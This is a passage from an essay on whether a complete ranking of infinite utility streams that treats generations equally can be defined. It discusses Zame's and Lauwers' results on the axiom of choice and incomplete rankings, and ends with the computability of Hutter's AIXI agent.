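In *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Zame (2007) proved that every complete ranking of this kind is non-measurable, so if we pick two streams at random, the probability that the first is better than the second is undefined. The proof is simplest for streams of zeros and ones generated by coin tosses.

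Suppose the probability did exist. Swapping finitely many generations in either stream never changes which is better, so by the Hewitt-Savage zero-one law, the probability that the first stream is better is either 0 or 1. The second stream is equally likely to be better, and the two probabilities can't both be 1, so both are 0 and two random streams tie with probability 1. This means we can fix one stream z* that ties with almost every random stream. Toss the coins for a stream z, then reverse the result of the first toss. The result is another random stream, so both versions almost certainly tie with z*, and therefore with each other. But the first generation is better off in one version and every other generation is the same in both, so they can't tie.

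Robert Solovay had shown in 1970 that without the full axiom of choice, we can't prove that non-measurable sets exist. So we can't prove without it that the trustee's ranking exists either. Zame adds that we can't prove from the standard axioms of set theory that any particular formula defines such a ranking, even if the formula mentions a real number of our choice. (If we add Gödel's axiom that all sets are constructible, some formula does define one, but most set theorists don't accept that axiom.) The digits of that real number could store the answers of any oracle, as the weight in the neural network did, so an oracle can't give the trustee her ranking.

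Zame also claimed that any ranking that treats generations equally leaves almost all pairs without a strict winner. Greinecker and Nielsen disprove this in a correction, also titled *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, by modifying Svensson's construction so that almost every pair has a strict winner. The mistake doesn't affect Zame's other theorems.

*Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set* (Lauwers 2010) gives a different proof, using pairs of policies that give good lives to alternating blocks of generations. For example, if the blocks start at the square numbers 1, 4, 9, 16, 25 and so on, one policy gives good lives to generations 1 to 3, 9 to 15, 25 to 35 and so on, and the other to generations 4 to 8, 16 to 24 and so on. Each policy gives everyone else bad lives. We can construct such a pair from any infinite set of starting dates, and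 a complete ranking must place one policy above the other or rank them equally. Lauwers shows that such a ranking would sort the infinite sets of dates into two classes, such that every infinite set contains another infinite set from the opposite class. Proving that such a sorting exists also requires the axiom of choice, and Lauwers concludes that nobody will ever find one.

### Holding the principles without the ranking

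The trustee can hold both principles without having any such ranking. If two policies differ for only finitely many generations, she can apply the principles by hand, and a short program can do the same. Suppose one policy gives three generations 0.3, 0.7 and 0.5, the other gives them 0.4, 0.2 and 0.7, and nobody else is affected. She sorts each set from lowest to highest and compares 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 with 0.2, 0.4, 0.7. The first policy is better in the first two places and equal in the third, so she prefers it.

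For the two policies based on square numbers, however, the lead in good lives keeps changing forever. The first policy leads by 3 to 0 after 3 generations, the second by 5 to 3 after 8, the first by 10 to 5 after 15, and the second by 14 to 10 after 24. The overtaking criterion, one of several explicit but incomplete rules that Zame lists, ranks a policy higher if its total eventually gets ahead and stays ahead, so it does not rank these two. The trustee's principles do not rank them either, because no finite number of swaps makes one policy at least as good as the other for everyone.

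She needn't be indifferent either. If the first policy also gave generation 4 a good life, she might well still be undecided, like the man choosing between law and music. So she lacks a preference between the policies, rather than ranking them equally and being unable to confirm it.

Her principles commit her at most to the claim that her judgements could form part of a complete ranking, and Svensson's proof shows that they could. Her judgements can be completed in different ways, which disagree about pairs on which she has no view, and nothing in her mind or behaviour selects one. If we forced her to choose, she would do so only for the finitely many pairs we put to her. Lauwers thinks that only criteria we can construct belong in a debate about what we owe to future generations, and recommends starting from an incomplete ranking.

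If K is a complete ranking of this kind, the transfer argument's second premise is true, even for a mind with an oracle. The conclusion is also easy to accept, because it isn't clear that anyone has a ranking of all endless streams, even though people clearly care about treating generations equally.

### An uncomputable agent with simple preferences

Theorists already use an agent beyond Turing machines as an ideal. Marcus Hutter's AIXI considers every environment that a program could produce, gives more weight to those with shorter programs, and learns from what it observes. It then takes the action with the highest expected reward. No program can compute its choices. If one could, some environment could run that program to predict AIXI's actions, give AIXI no reward while it acted as predicted, and give it the highest reward forever once it did anything else. AIXI would learn this and act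 differently, so the prediction would be wrong.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit-computable, because otherwise no real program could approach it. They report that AIXI is not limit-computable, but that a version that accepts slightly less than the highest expected reward is. Leike gives upper bounds on the computational power such agents need, and compares AIXI with an agent that already knows which computable environment it is in.

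| Agent | To choose the best action | To come within a small margin of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment | A halting oracle is enough | An ordinary program is enough |
| AIXI | The next stronger oracle is enough | A halting oracle is enough |

The two columns differ because an agent that must choose the best action and break ties by a fixed rule has to know whether two actions are exactly equally good.

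AIXI needs an oracle to work out how to get what it wants, but its preferences are much simpler. It wants a high total of rewards, each between 0 and 1, with later rewards counting for less. If the discounting follows a computable rule, a short program can read a record of rewards and calculate the total to any accuracy, just as one could for the agent that likes sunny days.
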